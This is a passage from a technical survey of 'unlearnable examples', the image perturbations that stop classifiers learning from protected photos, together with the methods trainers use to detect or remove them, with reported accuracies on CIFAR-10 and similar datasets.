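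The protector looks for noise that leaves the trained classifier with the highest possible loss on clean images. Finding it is hard because, as in Biggio and colleagues' attack on support vector machines, every change to the noise also changes the classifier. Feng and colleagues used two neural networks. A generator takes an image and produces noise for it within a set limit, and a classifier stands in for whatever the trainer will build. In each round, the classifier trains from scratch on images with the generator's current noise. At every training step, the computer also works out how different noise would have changed that step, and adjusts a copy of the generator to make the classifier worse on clean images. The copy replaces the generator at the end of each of the 500 rounds. The researchers kept the generator fixed during each round because the two networks never settled when they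 updated them in direct alternation. Updating a copy at each step saves memory because the computer doesn't have to store the whole course of the classifier's training.

On CIFAR-10, the noise reduced a small network's clean test accuracy from 77.3% to 28.8%. On MNIST, where the noise could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range, a much looser limit, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 0.25%. Random guessing would get about 10% of the digits right, so the network must still have been telling digits apart but giving them the wrong labels. In another version, the researchers chose which wrong labels the network should give, and it labeled 79.7% of test digits as one higher than the correct digit. The MNIST noise also misled support vector machines and random forests, which are not neural networks.

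Feng and colleagues then gave the trained classifiers the noise without the images. The CIFAR-10 classifier assigned the correct label to 73.0% of the noise patterns made for test images, and the MNIST classifier to 95.2%. Feng and colleagues conjectured that the classifiers had overfitted to the noise. Two years later, other researchers identified the property that made the noise so easy to overfit to.

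### Error-minimising noise

Huang and colleagues, who introduced the term "unlearnable examples", did not try to predict the result of training. They looked for noise that makes the training loss small:

min over θ of E[ min over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255.

Here f_θ is a surrogate, a network that the protector trains only to make the noise. The inner minimisation finds the noise δ that maximises the probability the surrogate assigns to the correct label y for each image x, and the outer one trains the surrogate on the noisy images. Both lower the same loss, whereas in Feng and colleagues' method the classifier is trained to lower its loss on noisy images and the generator is trained to raise the classifier's loss on clean ones.

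For CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues used a ResNet-18 as the surrogate and alternated between two steps:

1. Train the surrogate on ten batches of images with their current noise.
2. Keep the surrogate fixed and update the noise on every image 20 times, using x′ ← Π(x′ − α · sign(∇L)).

Each update moves every pixel value by α = 0.8/255 in the direction that lowers the loss, opposite to the gradient ∇L. Π then clips any value that has moved more than 8/255 from the original. Twenty updates are just enough to move a value across the permitted range. The process stops when the surrogate misclassifies fewer than 1% of the noisy images.

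The surrogate trains for only a few batches at a time because longer training would make the noise less effective. The surrogate would probably learn to recognise the objects, leaving little loss for the noise to remove.

This procedure makes sample-wise noise, with a different pattern for every image. Huang and colleagues also made class-wise noise, with one pattern for all images in a class. A ResNet-18 trained on the protected CIFAR-10 images had a clean test accuracy of 19.9% with sample-wise noise and 16.4% with class-wise noise, compared with about 95% when trained on unprotected images. On 100 ImageNet classes, with allowed changes of 16/255, the accuracies were 12.2% and 2.7%. The noise also worked on networks with different architectures from the surrogate's, though VGG-11 still reached 29.0% on CIFAR-10 with sample-wise noise.

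Class-wise noise takes less computation to make and lowers accuracy further, but it is easier to remove. All images in a class have the same pattern, so a trainer could estimate the pattern by averaging the images. The noise doesn't need optimising, since a random pattern for each class also ruined the trained network. Stopping training early, at about the 15th pass through the data, avoided most of the damage from random class-wise patterns but did not work against error-minimising noise. A different random pattern on every image did almost no harm, because the patterns had no connection with the labels.

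### Why a small loss stops useful learning

Once a network classifies an image confidently, the image has little influence on training. This is how the shortcut held back learning of the XOR rule in LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the correct class's score is 90 times smaller when that class has a probability of 0.99 than when it has a probability of 0.1. If the noise alone raises the probability to 0.99, the network learns almost nothing more from the image, even if it clearly shows a cat.

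The trainer's network starts with random parameters and doesn't yet respond to the noise, so its loss is high at first. The network reduces the loss by learning the noise, which is easier to learn than the objects. The gradients are then too small for the object features to develop. Huang and colleagues described this as tricking the model into believing that there is nothing to learn, although the network must first learn the noise.

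Tests on the trained networks support this account. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with error-minimising noise. The network correctly classified 99.99% of those images, but only 25.2% of the same images without the noise. The researchers then moved each noise pattern to a different image. The network gave 49.0% of these images the label associated with the noise. A network trained on clean images did so for 10.0%, the rate expected by chance. The first network had therefore learned to use the noise, although the 49.0% suggests that some patterns worked only on the image they were made for.

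### Error-maximising poisons

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, got an even lower accuracy with the opposite objective. They trained a network on clean images, kept its parameters θ* fixed, and looked for the noise that maximises

L(f_θ*(x + δ), y).

This is the standard way to make an adversarial example. With the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, a new ResNet-18 trained on these images with their original labels had 6.25% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images, below the 10% expected from guessing.

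Huang and colleagues had found that sample-wise error-maximising noise did not stop networks from learning. They had used 20 optimisation steps, whereas Fowl and colleagues used 250 and applied data augmentation while making the noise.

These images have a very high loss on the network used to make them, so the idea that there is nothing left to learn can't explain why they work. Fowl and colleagues proposed that the noise contains real features of the wrong class. To make a network classify a dog as a cat, the noise adds faint patterns that networks associate with cats. A network trained on these images, which are still labelled "dog", learns to associate the patterns with dogs. Clean photographs of cats contain the same patterns, so the network classifies them as dogs.

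To check this, the researchers made noise that pushed all the images of each class towards one chosen wrong class. Networks trained on these images confused exactly those pairs of classes. The researchers also relabelled the ordinary error-maximising images with the wrong classes that the original network had assigned to them, so a dog altered to look like a cat was labelled "cat". A ResNet-18 trained with these labels reached 75.7% accuracy on clean test images, up from 6.25%. A trainer can't normally undo the protection this way, because the relabelling requires the protector's network, and training such a network requires clean data.

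Targeting the noise at a specific wrong class for each original class made the most difference on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Ordinary error-maximising noise reduced accuracy from 66.6% to 36.6%, while targeted noise reduced it to 1.5%. The ordinary noise pushed images towards relatively few classes, so it was less useful for telling the labels apart, and the networks may have partly ignored it.

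A network can learn from the images and still have very low accuracy. If it calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat, its accuracy is 0%, but it can distinguish the two, and anyone who noticed the pattern could swap the names. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, therefore prefer to judge protection by how close accuracy comes to the accuracy of random guessing.

### A linear rule that sorts the noise

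Noise that minimises the loss and noise that maximises it both ruined the trained networks, so researchers looked for what they had in common. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* reported a simple test of four methods: Feng and colleagues' generator, error-minimising noise, error-maximising noise, and neural tangent generalisation attacks, which use a mathematical approximation of how very wide networks train. The researchers trained a logistic regression model, which scores each class with just a weighted sum of the pixel values, to predict each image's label from its noise alone.

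The model fitted the noise from three of the methods perfectly. It reached 91.5% on error-maximising noise, or 100% when the protector had chosen the wrong classes. The same kind of model could fit only 49.9% of the clean CIFAR-10 images, so memorisation is unlikely to explain these results.

This finding linked the protective noise to research on shortcuts. The noise predicts the label only in the training data, and it is about as simple as a cue can be. Networks in Shah and colleagues' experiments relied on such simple cues over more complex ones. None of the four methods was designed to produce noise that a linear model could classify.

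Effective noise has this property, but that doesn't show that the property makes it effective. To test this, the researchers made simple noise without using images or neural networks. They assigned each class a corner of a high-dimensional cube and drew a random point near that corner for every image in the class. For a CIFAR-10 image, the point has 25 coordinates, each of which fills a block of 8 by 8 pixels in a 5 by 5 grid. The method crops the grid to the size of the image, then scales the pattern down until the typical (root-mean-square) change to a pixel value is at most 6/255.

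A ResNet-18 trained on images with this synthetic noise classified 13.5% of clean test images correctly. Generating the noise for all of CIFAR-10 took less than three seconds on a CPU, compared with about an hour on a GPU for either error-minimising or error-maximising noise.

However, being easy to sort was not enough to make the noise effective. When the researchers gave every pixel its own value instead of using blocks, networks trained with the usual random crops and flips still reached high accuracy. They suggest that blocks help because neighbouring pixels have similar values, as in natural images. Unlike a fine pattern, a block also mostly overlaps with itself when a crop shifts the image by a few pixels. Researchers later found effective noise that a linear model cannot sort, so being easy to sort is not strictly necessary either.

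### Autoregressive noise and single pixels

Once researchers knew that a simple cue was enough, they could design one for the kind of network they expected the trainer to use. In *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) designed noise for the sliding filters of convolutional networks. In autoregressive noise, each new value is a weighted sum of earlier ones.

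A one-dimensional example shows why filters detect this noise easily. If a sequence starts with 4 and 2, and each later value is the average of the previous two, it continues with 3, 2.5 and 2.75. A filter with the weights 0.5, 0.5 and −1 gives zero at every position, for example 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 − 3 = 0. If another class used weights of 0.2 and 0.8, its filter would give 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 − 3 = −0.6 at the same position. The filter that gives zero everywhere identifies the class. Making the noise fainter doesn't affect this, because scaling down every value leaves that filter's output at zero.

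For images, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used a window of 3 by 3 pixels, in which eight values determine the ninth. Each class has its own set of eight weights for each colour channel. The noise starts from random numbers, so every image gets a different pattern, but all the patterns in a class obey the same rule. Averaging the images in a class therefore doesn't reveal a common pattern, although it does with class-wise noise. To show that the rules are easy to detect, the researchers set the parameters of a three-layer network by hand, and it classified the noise perfectly without any training.

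A ResNet-18 trained on the protected CIFAR-10 images had an accuracy of 11.8% on clean test images. The researchers limited the total change to each image rather than the change to each value, which allows a typical change of 4.6/255 per value. Reusing the same ten sets of weights on two other datasets gave accuracies of 6.8% and 11.7%. The protector needs to know only each image's class. Somewhat to the researchers' surprise, the noise also reduced the accuracy of a vision transformer, which isn't built around sliding filters, to 19.7%.

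Wu and colleagues reduced the cue to one pixel per image. They set the same pixel to the same colour in every image of a class. To choose the pixel and colour, a program tries eight extreme colours, such as pure black or pure red, at each of the 1,024 positions in a CIFAR-10 image. It scores each of the 8,192 combinations by the average change it would make to the images in the class, divided by the variance of that change. A high score means the new colour differs strongly and consistently from the original pixels. For instance, a black pixel in the top corner would score well if that corner is bright sky in most aeroplane photographs.

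A ResNet-18 trained on these images reached only 15.6% accuracy. The method exceeds the 8/255 limit because it can change a pixel from white to black, but it alters only one pixel per image. The objects remain easy to recognise, and a network trained on clean images still classified 99.5% of the altered training images correctly. When Wu and colleagues moved the altered pixels to images from other classes, their network gave 72.4% of those images the label associated with the pixel.

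### Noise from a linear classifier

Liu and colleagues used the earlier finding as a recipe. If a linear model can sort effective noise, a protector should be able to make the noise with a linear model and no neural network at all. They first train a linear classifier f on the clean images. Then they keep it fixed and adjust the noise δ for each image to minimise

0.9 · CE(f(δ), y) + 0.1 · KL(f(x − δ), uniform),

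and release the image x − δ. CE is the cross-entropy loss, so the first term makes the noise a clear signal for the label. KL measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. The second term makes the classifier spread its prediction evenly over all classes when it sees the released image, which removes the simple natural cues it would otherwise use. (A linear classifier gets about 40% on CIFAR-10 from such cues.) Because the protector subtracts the noise, the trainer's network sees the signal in reverse, but it can learn this just as easily.

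A ResNet-18 trained on the protected CIFAR-10 images had a clean test accuracy of 12.8%. Almost all of the effect came from the first term, the label signal. In a separate set of tests, accuracy was 90.7% without that term and 13.1% without the second.

The table compares methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The third and fourth columns come from Liu and colleagues, who ran the methods on the same hardware and trained networks on the resulting images with random crops and flips.

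| Noise | Clean test accuracy, original study | Clean test accuracy, Liu and colleagues | Time to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 19.9% | 24.8% | 28 minutes |
| Error-maximising, chosen wrong class | 7.3% | 19.1% | 11 hours |
| Synthetic blocks | 13.5% | 23.9% | 2.5 seconds |
| Autoregressive | 11.8% | 17.6% | 4.2 hours |
| Linear classifier | 12.8% | 12.9% | 41 seconds |

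Accuracies differed by up to 12 percentage points between laboratories, so small differences between methods mean little. Autoregressive noise took surprisingly long to generate, given that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe it as fast. All these figures apply only when the trainer starts from random parameters and takes no countermeasures.

Liu and colleagues argue that protective noise works by making deep networks behave more like linear models. To test this, they changed each pixel value in the test images by 1/255 in the direction that raises the loss, an attack that is particularly effective against linear models. A network trained on half clean and half protected images lost 44.4 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 28.0 for one trained only on clean images. Seven other kinds of protective noise also increased the drop in accuracy. The test is indirect, though, because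 a network that relies on very faint patterns would be sensitive to small changes whether or not it was close to linear.

### Protecting part of a dataset

The results so far are for datasets in which every image carries noise, but accuracy recovers quickly when some images are clean. Huang and colleagues protected different shares of CIFAR-10 with sample-wise error-minimising noise, then trained one network on all the images and another on only the clean ones.

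| Share of images protected | Accuracy, clean images only | Accuracy, all images |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| 40% | 92.6% | 93.1% |
| 60% | 89.8% | 91.9% |
| 80% | 84.3% | 86.9% |
| 100% | – | 19.9% |

With 80% of the images protected, the classifier still reaches 86.9% accuracy, because the 10,000 clean images are enough to learn the ten classes fairly well and the noise in the other images doesn't spoil them. The noise does largely keep the protected images from helping, since adding 40,000 of them raised accuracy by only 2.6 percentage points. In similar tests with their own noise, Liu and colleagues found that 45,000 protected images helped less than 5,000 more clean ones would have.

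They also offer an explanation based on gradients. Let α be the share of protected images, g_c the average gradient of the loss on the clean images, and g_u the average gradient on the protected ones. After a small training step of size η, the loss on the clean images changes by about

−η g_c · [α g_u + (1 − α) g_c].

If the two gradients are at right angles, g_c · g_u is zero and the change is −η(1 − α)‖g_c‖². With 80% of the images protected, each step still reduces the clean loss, but only by a fifth as much as it would if none were protected.

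The gradients are not at right angles throughout training. Liu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the gradients for clean and protected versions of the same images. With their own noise, it was 0.63 before training and 0.56 after the first pass, and was close to zero only from the third pass onward. With autoregressive noise, it stayed above 0.9 for four passes. They trained only on protected data, so the explanation is less certain for a mixture of clean and protected data.

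Adding protected images to clean ones might make a model less accurate. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found this for autoregressive noise at every share of protected images they tested. A network trained on the clean 40% of CIFAR-10 reached 90.8% accuracy, and adding the protected 60% reduced this to 87.6%. With 10% clean, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 76.1%, and with 5% clean it fell from 75.0% to 62.7%, although the last result varied considerably between runs. Liu and colleagues got the opposite result for the same noise at 10% clean. Their network reached 79.6% with the protected images, while networks trained on clean subsets of that size reached about 70%.

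Protection is much more effective when it covers a whole class. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* reports an experiment in which one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes carried noise, leaving the trainer with clean images of every class but that one. With error-minimising noise, the network correctly classified 2.4% of clean test images from the protected class and 94.6% of those from the other nine. Synthetic noise gave almost the same result.

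### One person's pictures in a web crawl

One person's 1,000 posted pictures would make up 0.00025% of a training set the size of CLIP's. Adding perturbations to them will not noticeably lower the model's accuracy, so it gives the trainer no reason to leave them out. The model will still learn what dogs and beaches look like from other people's photographs. At best, the perturbations limit what it learns from this person's pictures.

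Perturbing photographs may protect a person more if the trainer wants to recognise them in particular, because their pictures then form a separate class. Huang and colleagues tested this on WebFace, a dataset of photographs of 10,575 people. They protected all the training images of 50 people, using noise made with the aid of photographs of 100 people from another dataset. The trained network identified the protected people in 16% of clean test photographs and everyone else in 86%. Fowl and colleagues reduced the figure for protected people to 8%, and synthetic noise gave 13.6%.

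In these tests, the trainer had no clean training images of the protected people. In practice, friends may post unprotected photographs of them, and someone may already have collected their own older photographs. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that a modest share of clean images could be enough for the trainer to learn the class. The noise also has to match the trainer's labels, which is plausible when the label is the person's name but harder to arrange when the label comes from the caption beside the picture. None of these studies trained a model on a real web crawl.

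Protection was also weaker against face verification, in which a system compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. The network trained on WebFace with 50 protected people still did this well for those people, although not quite as well as for the others. It had learned to tell faces apart from clean pictures of the other 10,525 people, and could apply this to faces it had never learned to name. A model such as CLIP also compares embeddings, so it may have the same advantage.

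A company that hosts the pictures could more realistically alter all of them. Fowl and colleagues suggest that a social media site could add noise to every image before showing it to the public. Scraped copies would then be less useful to others, while the company would keep the clean originals and its advantage in training models.

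## How trainers learned from protected images anyway, 2021–2026

A company that perturbs every image it hosts still can't control how others train on the copies. From 2021, researchers also looked for ways to train on protected images despite the perturbations. Within two years, they had several countermeasures that restored clean test accuracy to 80–90% for models trained on fully protected CIFAR-10, and researchers working on protection responded by designing noise to withstand them.

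### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is an older technique for making finished models resist adversarial examples. Before each update, the computer changes the training images in whatever way raises the loss most, within a limit ε, and then trains on the changed images with their correct labels:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

The limit ε is the training radius. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021), Tao, Feng and colleagues explained why adversarial training should work against protective noise. If the protector changed each pixel value by at most 8/255, the original image lies within 8/255 of the protected one. Training with a radius of 8/255 therefore covers the original too, even though the trainer never sees it. They proved that a model's average loss on the original images is at most its adversarial loss on the protected ones. They did not prove that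 training will make the adversarial loss small.

In a simplified case, each image has one strong feature, which averages 1 in the direction of the correct label, and thousands of weak ones, which average 0.01. A protector who can change each value by 0.02 can lower the weak features to −0.01, so that they point to the wrong label, or raise them to 0.03, so that they look three times as informative. Either change misleads an ordinary classifier, which adds up the weak features. A trainer with a radius of 0.02 assumes that every value could shift by that much towards the wrong label. The strong feature then still counts for 0.98. A weak feature at −0.01 counts for 0, because the shift could reverse it, and one at 0.03 counts for 0.01, its original value.

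Tao and colleagues tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a radius of 8/255. On images with noise from Feng and colleagues' generator, it raised clean test accuracy from 15.8% to 82.8%. On images with one random pattern per class, it raised accuracy from 10.1% to 84.6%. Adding random noise of the same size during training gave only 17.1% and 27.6%, respectively, so most of the gain came from searching for the worst-case change to each image.

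Adversarial training reached 85.2% accuracy on unprotected images, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training, so a trainer who uses it as a precaution loses about nine percentage points if none of the images were protected. Each update also takes about eleven times as much computation with ten search steps per batch, which is a common choice.

The same idea works against a much larger shortcut if the trainer knows where it is. Adversarial training had failed to stop networks from using only the digit in Shah and colleagues' images, each of which stacked a digit on a photograph. Tao and colleagues let the search change the digit without limit but kept the photograph fixed. One network then classified 91.2% of test images correctly when the digits were random, up from 49.1%.

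### Robust error-minimising noise

Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, designed noise that anticipates adversarial training. Ordinary error-minimising noise keeps the loss low on the released image, but small further changes can raise it again, and then the network has something to learn. Their method includes those changes in the objective:

min over θ of E[ min over δ_u of max over δ_a of L(f_θ(x + δ_u + δ_a), y) ], with ‖δ_u‖∞ ≤ ρ_u and ‖δ_a‖∞ ≤ ρ_a.

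The innermost step imitates the trainer by finding the change δ_a that raises the loss most. The middle step finds the protective noise δ_u that keeps the loss low despite that change, and the outer step trains the surrogate network on the result. The protector's limit ρ_u has to be larger than the trainer's limit ρ_a. Otherwise the imitated trainer could restore the original image by setting δ_a to −δ_u, and no protective noise could push the loss below its value on that image.

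The noise must also work after random crops and flips, so Fu and colleagues averaged over such changes when generating it. This step lowered an adversarially trained network's accuracy on the protected images from 89.4% to 48.2%.

Their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 show how the training radius affects each kind of noise. The protector's noise limit is 8/255 throughout, and the robust noise is designed for a training radius of 4/255.

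| Training radius | Unprotected | Error-minimising | Error-maximising, chosen wrong class | Robust error-minimising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.7% | 13.2% | 22.5% | 27.1% |
| 1/255 | 93.7% | 22.1% | 92.2% | 28.2% |
| 2/255 | 92.4% | 71.4% | 90.5% | 30.7% |
| 3/255 | 90.9% | 87.7% | 89.6% | 35.8% |
| 4/255 | 89.5% | 88.6% | 88.0% | 48.2% |

Error-maximising noise fails at the smallest radius, where adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean data by only about one percentage point. Robust noise still works at much larger radii, but its three nested steps took 22.6 hours for CIFAR-10, compared with 0.4 hours for ordinary error-minimising noise. It also barely affected DenseNet-121, another network design, which reached 81.5% accuracy when trained on the protected images and 83.3% when trained on clean ones.

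Robust noise was also less effective when some images were clean. With 80% of CIFAR-10 protected and a radius of 4/255, a network trained on all the images reached 88.1% accuracy, while one trained only on the clean 20% reached 79.4%, so the protected images added nearly nine percentage points. At a radius of 2/255, they did not improve accuracy (83.0% with them, 83.4% without).

*Stable Unlearnable Example* (2023) trained the noise against random changes instead of worst-case ones, which avoids the compute-intensive inner search. In later tests in *DiffUE* (Meerza, Ozturk and colleagues, 2026), adversarial training with a radius of 4/255 reached 46.9% on this noise and 64.6% on robust noise. Fu and colleagues had reported 48.2% on robust noise, another sign that these figures vary a good deal between laboratories.

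### Training radius against perturbation limit

A trainer can counter robust noise by increasing the radius. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023), Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues used a radius of 8/255 and only three search steps, and accuracy after training on images with robust noise rose from 26.9% to 87.1%. The same training on unprotected images gave 87.2%, so the noise had almost no effect.

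Zhu, Yu and Gao (2024), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, studied how large the adversarial training radius has to be. They proved that a protector whose perturbation limit is four times that radius can find one pattern per class that a linear classifier can still separate after any change within the radius, so the shortcut survives adversarial training. At the usual limit of 8/255, this would cover trainers with a radius of up to 2/255. However, for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, the proof requires about 1.8 million pixel values per image at that radius, and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072.

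The experiments still showed the expected pattern. On images with error-minimising noise, adversarial training without crops or flips reached 10.1% accuracy at a radius of 2/255 and 69.9% at 4/255. Accuracy peaked at 76.5% at 6/255, slightly below the protector's limit. It then fell to 72.1% at 8/255 and 61.7% at 16/255, because guarding against larger changes also makes the real features harder to use.

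A protector can defeat adversarial training by ignoring the limit on how much each pixel may change. Wu and colleagues' one-pixel changes are far larger than any radius that adversarial training can practically use. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that classifiers trained on these images reached 15.4% accuracy with ordinary training and 11.8% with adversarial training.

### Greyscale and JPEG

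Adversarial training required a lot of computation, and researchers had no less demanding countermeasure that they considered effective. Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023), in *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, showed that ordinary image compression could counter the protective noise. In tests against 12 kinds of noise, compression restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 81.73% on average.

Converting an image to greyscale removes noise that lies in the differences between colours, but not noise that brightens all three colours together. A common formula for the grey value is 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. If the noise adds 6 to a pixel's red value and subtracts 3 from its green value, the grey value changes by only 0.299 × 6 − 0.587 × 3, or about 0.03.

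JPEG compression removes fine patterns. It divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, using larger steps for finer patterns. With a step of 40, a fine pattern of strength 12 rounds to 0. Coarse patterns mostly survive, and so does most of what a person sees.

Which method works depends on the noise. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* attributes this to the protector's surrogate network, since different surrogates produce noise with different properties. In Meerza and colleagues' results for error-minimising noise, a network trained on greyscale images reached 83.2% accuracy, while one trained on JPEG versions reached only 45.2%. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* also tested noise adapted to withstand compression and found that it did not solve the protector's problem.

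### Augmentation that raises the loss

UEraser, which Qin and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the search for a high loss but drops the small limit on pixel changes. *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (Dang, Sura and Xiong, 2026) describes how it works. UEraser makes several altered versions of each training image with strong transformations, such as swapping the colour channels, and trains the network on the version with the highest loss. If the network has been relying on the noise, the noise is probably no longer recognisable in that version. After the early part of training, a single random version per image is enough. The method takes 200 passes through the data instead of 30.

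Zhu and colleagues compared the main countermeasures on CIFAR-10. Their own method, shown in the last column, combines strong augmentation with adversarial noise generated on a two-layer network. They add the noise once, before the main training. Generating it on the two-layer network took less than a third of the time needed with a ResNet-18.

| Protective noise | No countermeasure | Adversarial training | UEraser | Compression | Zhu and colleagues |
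|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 10.1% | 84.0% | 86.4% | 85.2% | 88.0% |
| Error-maximising | 7.2% | 84.8% | 47.5% | 84.4% | 61.2% |
| Robust error-minimising | 25.3% | 81.1% | 78.4% | 83.8% | 79.3% |
| Neural tangent | 11.2% | 84.2% | 82.2% | 85.6% | 89.0% |
| Autoregressive | 17.2% | 85.3% | 87.2% | 85.1% | 80.2% |
| Class-wise random blocks | 19.9% | 85.8% | 82.7% | 67.1% | 93.5% |

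Every kind of noise in the table has at least one countermeasure that defeats it by a wide margin. A trainer who doesn't know which noise the images carry can try several countermeasures, but needs some clean test images to see which one worked. Held-out images from the protected set would carry the same noise, so accuracy on them would look excellent whether or not the countermeasure worked.

Dang and colleagues tried to replace UEraser's hand-picked transformations with learned ones. They first trained a surrogate network on protected images until it relied on the protective noise. With that network fixed, they used gradient ascent to choose sequences of transformations that raised its loss, with penalties for changing the images too much. On CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise, a ResNet-18 reached 80.0% accuracy with the learned policy and 77.29% with random choices from the same transformations.

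The learned policy's advantage over random choice is small and narrow. On two other network designs, the two were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. When the researchers applied the policy to other kinds of noise, it often did much worse than random choice (22.1% against 48.0% on autoregressive noise, and 55.0% against 80.3% on neural tangent noise). A policy learned for neural tangent noise reached 85.9%. The older UEraser beat the learned policies on every kind of noise, with 83.9% on error-minimising noise and 88–90% on the rest. It also beat random choice on all but the noise from Feng and colleagues' generator, where random choice scored 90.4% and UEraser 89.7%.

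Dang and colleagues suggest that a policy transfers to noise that a linear model can classify about as easily as the noise the policy was trained on. Their main example of good transfer is error-maximising noise, but the accuracies they list for it are identical to those for error-minimising noise under both policies, which may be a copying error.

### Projecting out class-wise noise

Noise that a linear model can sort is also noise that a linear model can find. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used this in a countermeasure called orthogonal projection. The trainer fits a logistic regression model to the protected images for a few passes. On CIFAR-10, this gives ten lists of 3,072 weights, one per class, which point in the directions that best predict the labels. A standard calculation (QR decomposition) turns them into ten directions q_1 to q_10 of length 1 at right angles to each other. The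 trainer then removes each image's component along all of them,

x_new = x − Σ_k (q_k · x) q_k,

and trains an ordinary network on what is left. With the one-pixel shortcut, for instance, the linear model picks out the altered pixels, and the projection removes their influence.

The next table gives Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' results for a ResNet-18. The last column comes from a separate experiment, described below, in which they trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean images.

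| Protective noise | No countermeasure | Adversarial training | Orthogonal projection | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pattern per class | 10.0% | 86.4% | 90.4% | 66.8% |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 14.5% | 85.6% | 90.0% | 34.1% |
| One pixel | 15.4% | 11.8% | 87.9% | 47.7% |
| Synthetic blocks | 25.8% | 86.2% | 88.0% | 43.3% |
| Neural tangent | 40.8% | 84.9% | 82.2% | 57.1% |
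| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 24.6% | 85.6% | 65.2% | 39.6% |
| Error-maximising | 8.0% | 85.3% | 14.7% | 70.0% |
| Autoregressive | 13.8% | 84.1% | 13.0% | 58.7% |
| Robust error-minimising | 26.9% | 87.1% | 25.8% | 41.0% |

Projection beat adversarial training on all the class-wise noise, with a fraction of the computation. It lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.4% to 90.2%, since the ten directions also carry some real information. It did little or nothing against several kinds of sample-wise noise. The linear model is trained on noise mixed with the pictures, so it may not isolate a pattern that it could classify perfectly if the noise were presented alone.

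Autoregressive noise also resists because a linear model sorts it poorly, which makes it an exception to the finding in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* that such models can sort protective noise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fitted a linear model to the noise alone, and it reached only 39.6% accuracy even on its training examples, compared with 53.9% for clean CIFAR-10 images. A small convolutional network can still sort the noise, so the researchers propose that simplicity in this broader sense better describes what effective noise has in common.

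### Useful features under the noise

A network with 10% accuracy may still have learned features of the objects that its last layer doesn't use. To test this, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues had proposed for repairing biased networks. They trained networks on protected CIFAR-10 images and saved a copy after every pass through the training data. For each copy, they kept the earlier layers fixed and fitted a new last layer with 5,000 clean images.

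The baseline is the 36.0% that a network with random, untrained layers reached this way. The network trained on error-maximising noise went from 8.0% to 70.0%. Six of the 11 kinds of noise tested gave results at least ten percentage points above the baseline. Error-minimising noise was the most effective at preventing networks from learning useful features. Its sample-wise version gave 39.6%, and its class-wise version gave 34.1%, slightly below the baseline.

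With error-maximising noise, which contains real features of other classes, and with neural tangent noise, the useful features kept improving throughout training. With autoregressive noise and random class-wise patterns, useful features appeared in the first few passes through the data, but the network then began to rely on the noise and gradually lost them.

These results measure what the networks learned more than they offer a practical countermeasure. The researchers reported the best saved copy of the network for each kind of noise. A trainer with 5,000 clean images could also more simply train on those alone, which gave between 70% and 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the tests of partial protection. But the results do show that a network can learn a good deal even when its accuracy is low. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues recommend that protectors use the same test to audit new methods.

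### Detecting protected datasets

Trainers can also detect the noise because it is simple. Zhu and colleagues proposed training a very small network on a suspect dataset and checking how well it fits. A two-layer network fitted 57.3% of the clean CIFAR-10 training images, but more than 97% of the images under each of the six kinds of noise in their main comparison. A fit above 70% suggests that the dataset is protected.

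Their other test uses a larger network, a ResNet-18. The trainer splits the suspect data in two, shifts every pixel value in one half by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, trains the network on that half, and tests it on the unshifted half. This shift ruins most of the picture but leaves the fine pattern of the noise intact. With a shift of −0.5, accuracy was 49.1% on clean CIFAR-10 and between 97.9% and 100% on the protected versions.

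With a threshold of 70%, each of these two tests missed one protected dataset across several datasets and kinds of noise. Neither test raised a false alarm, but only three clean datasets were tested. The second test still worked when 60% of the images contained noise, but became unreliable at 40%.

Both tests can show that a dataset as a whole is protected, but they can't identify individual protected images. A company that downloads a fully protected collection could discover the protection within hours, but the tests would miss one person's protected photographs in a web crawl.

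### Purification by diffusion models

Diffusion models, used in many image generators, learn to turn random noise into pictures by removing a little of it at a time. A trainer can use one to clean protected images. The trainer first adds enough random noise to an image to hide the protective pattern. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, filling in details typical of the clean images it was trained on. The objects survive because their outlines are still visible through the added noise, but nothing in the model's training leads it to recreate the protective pattern.

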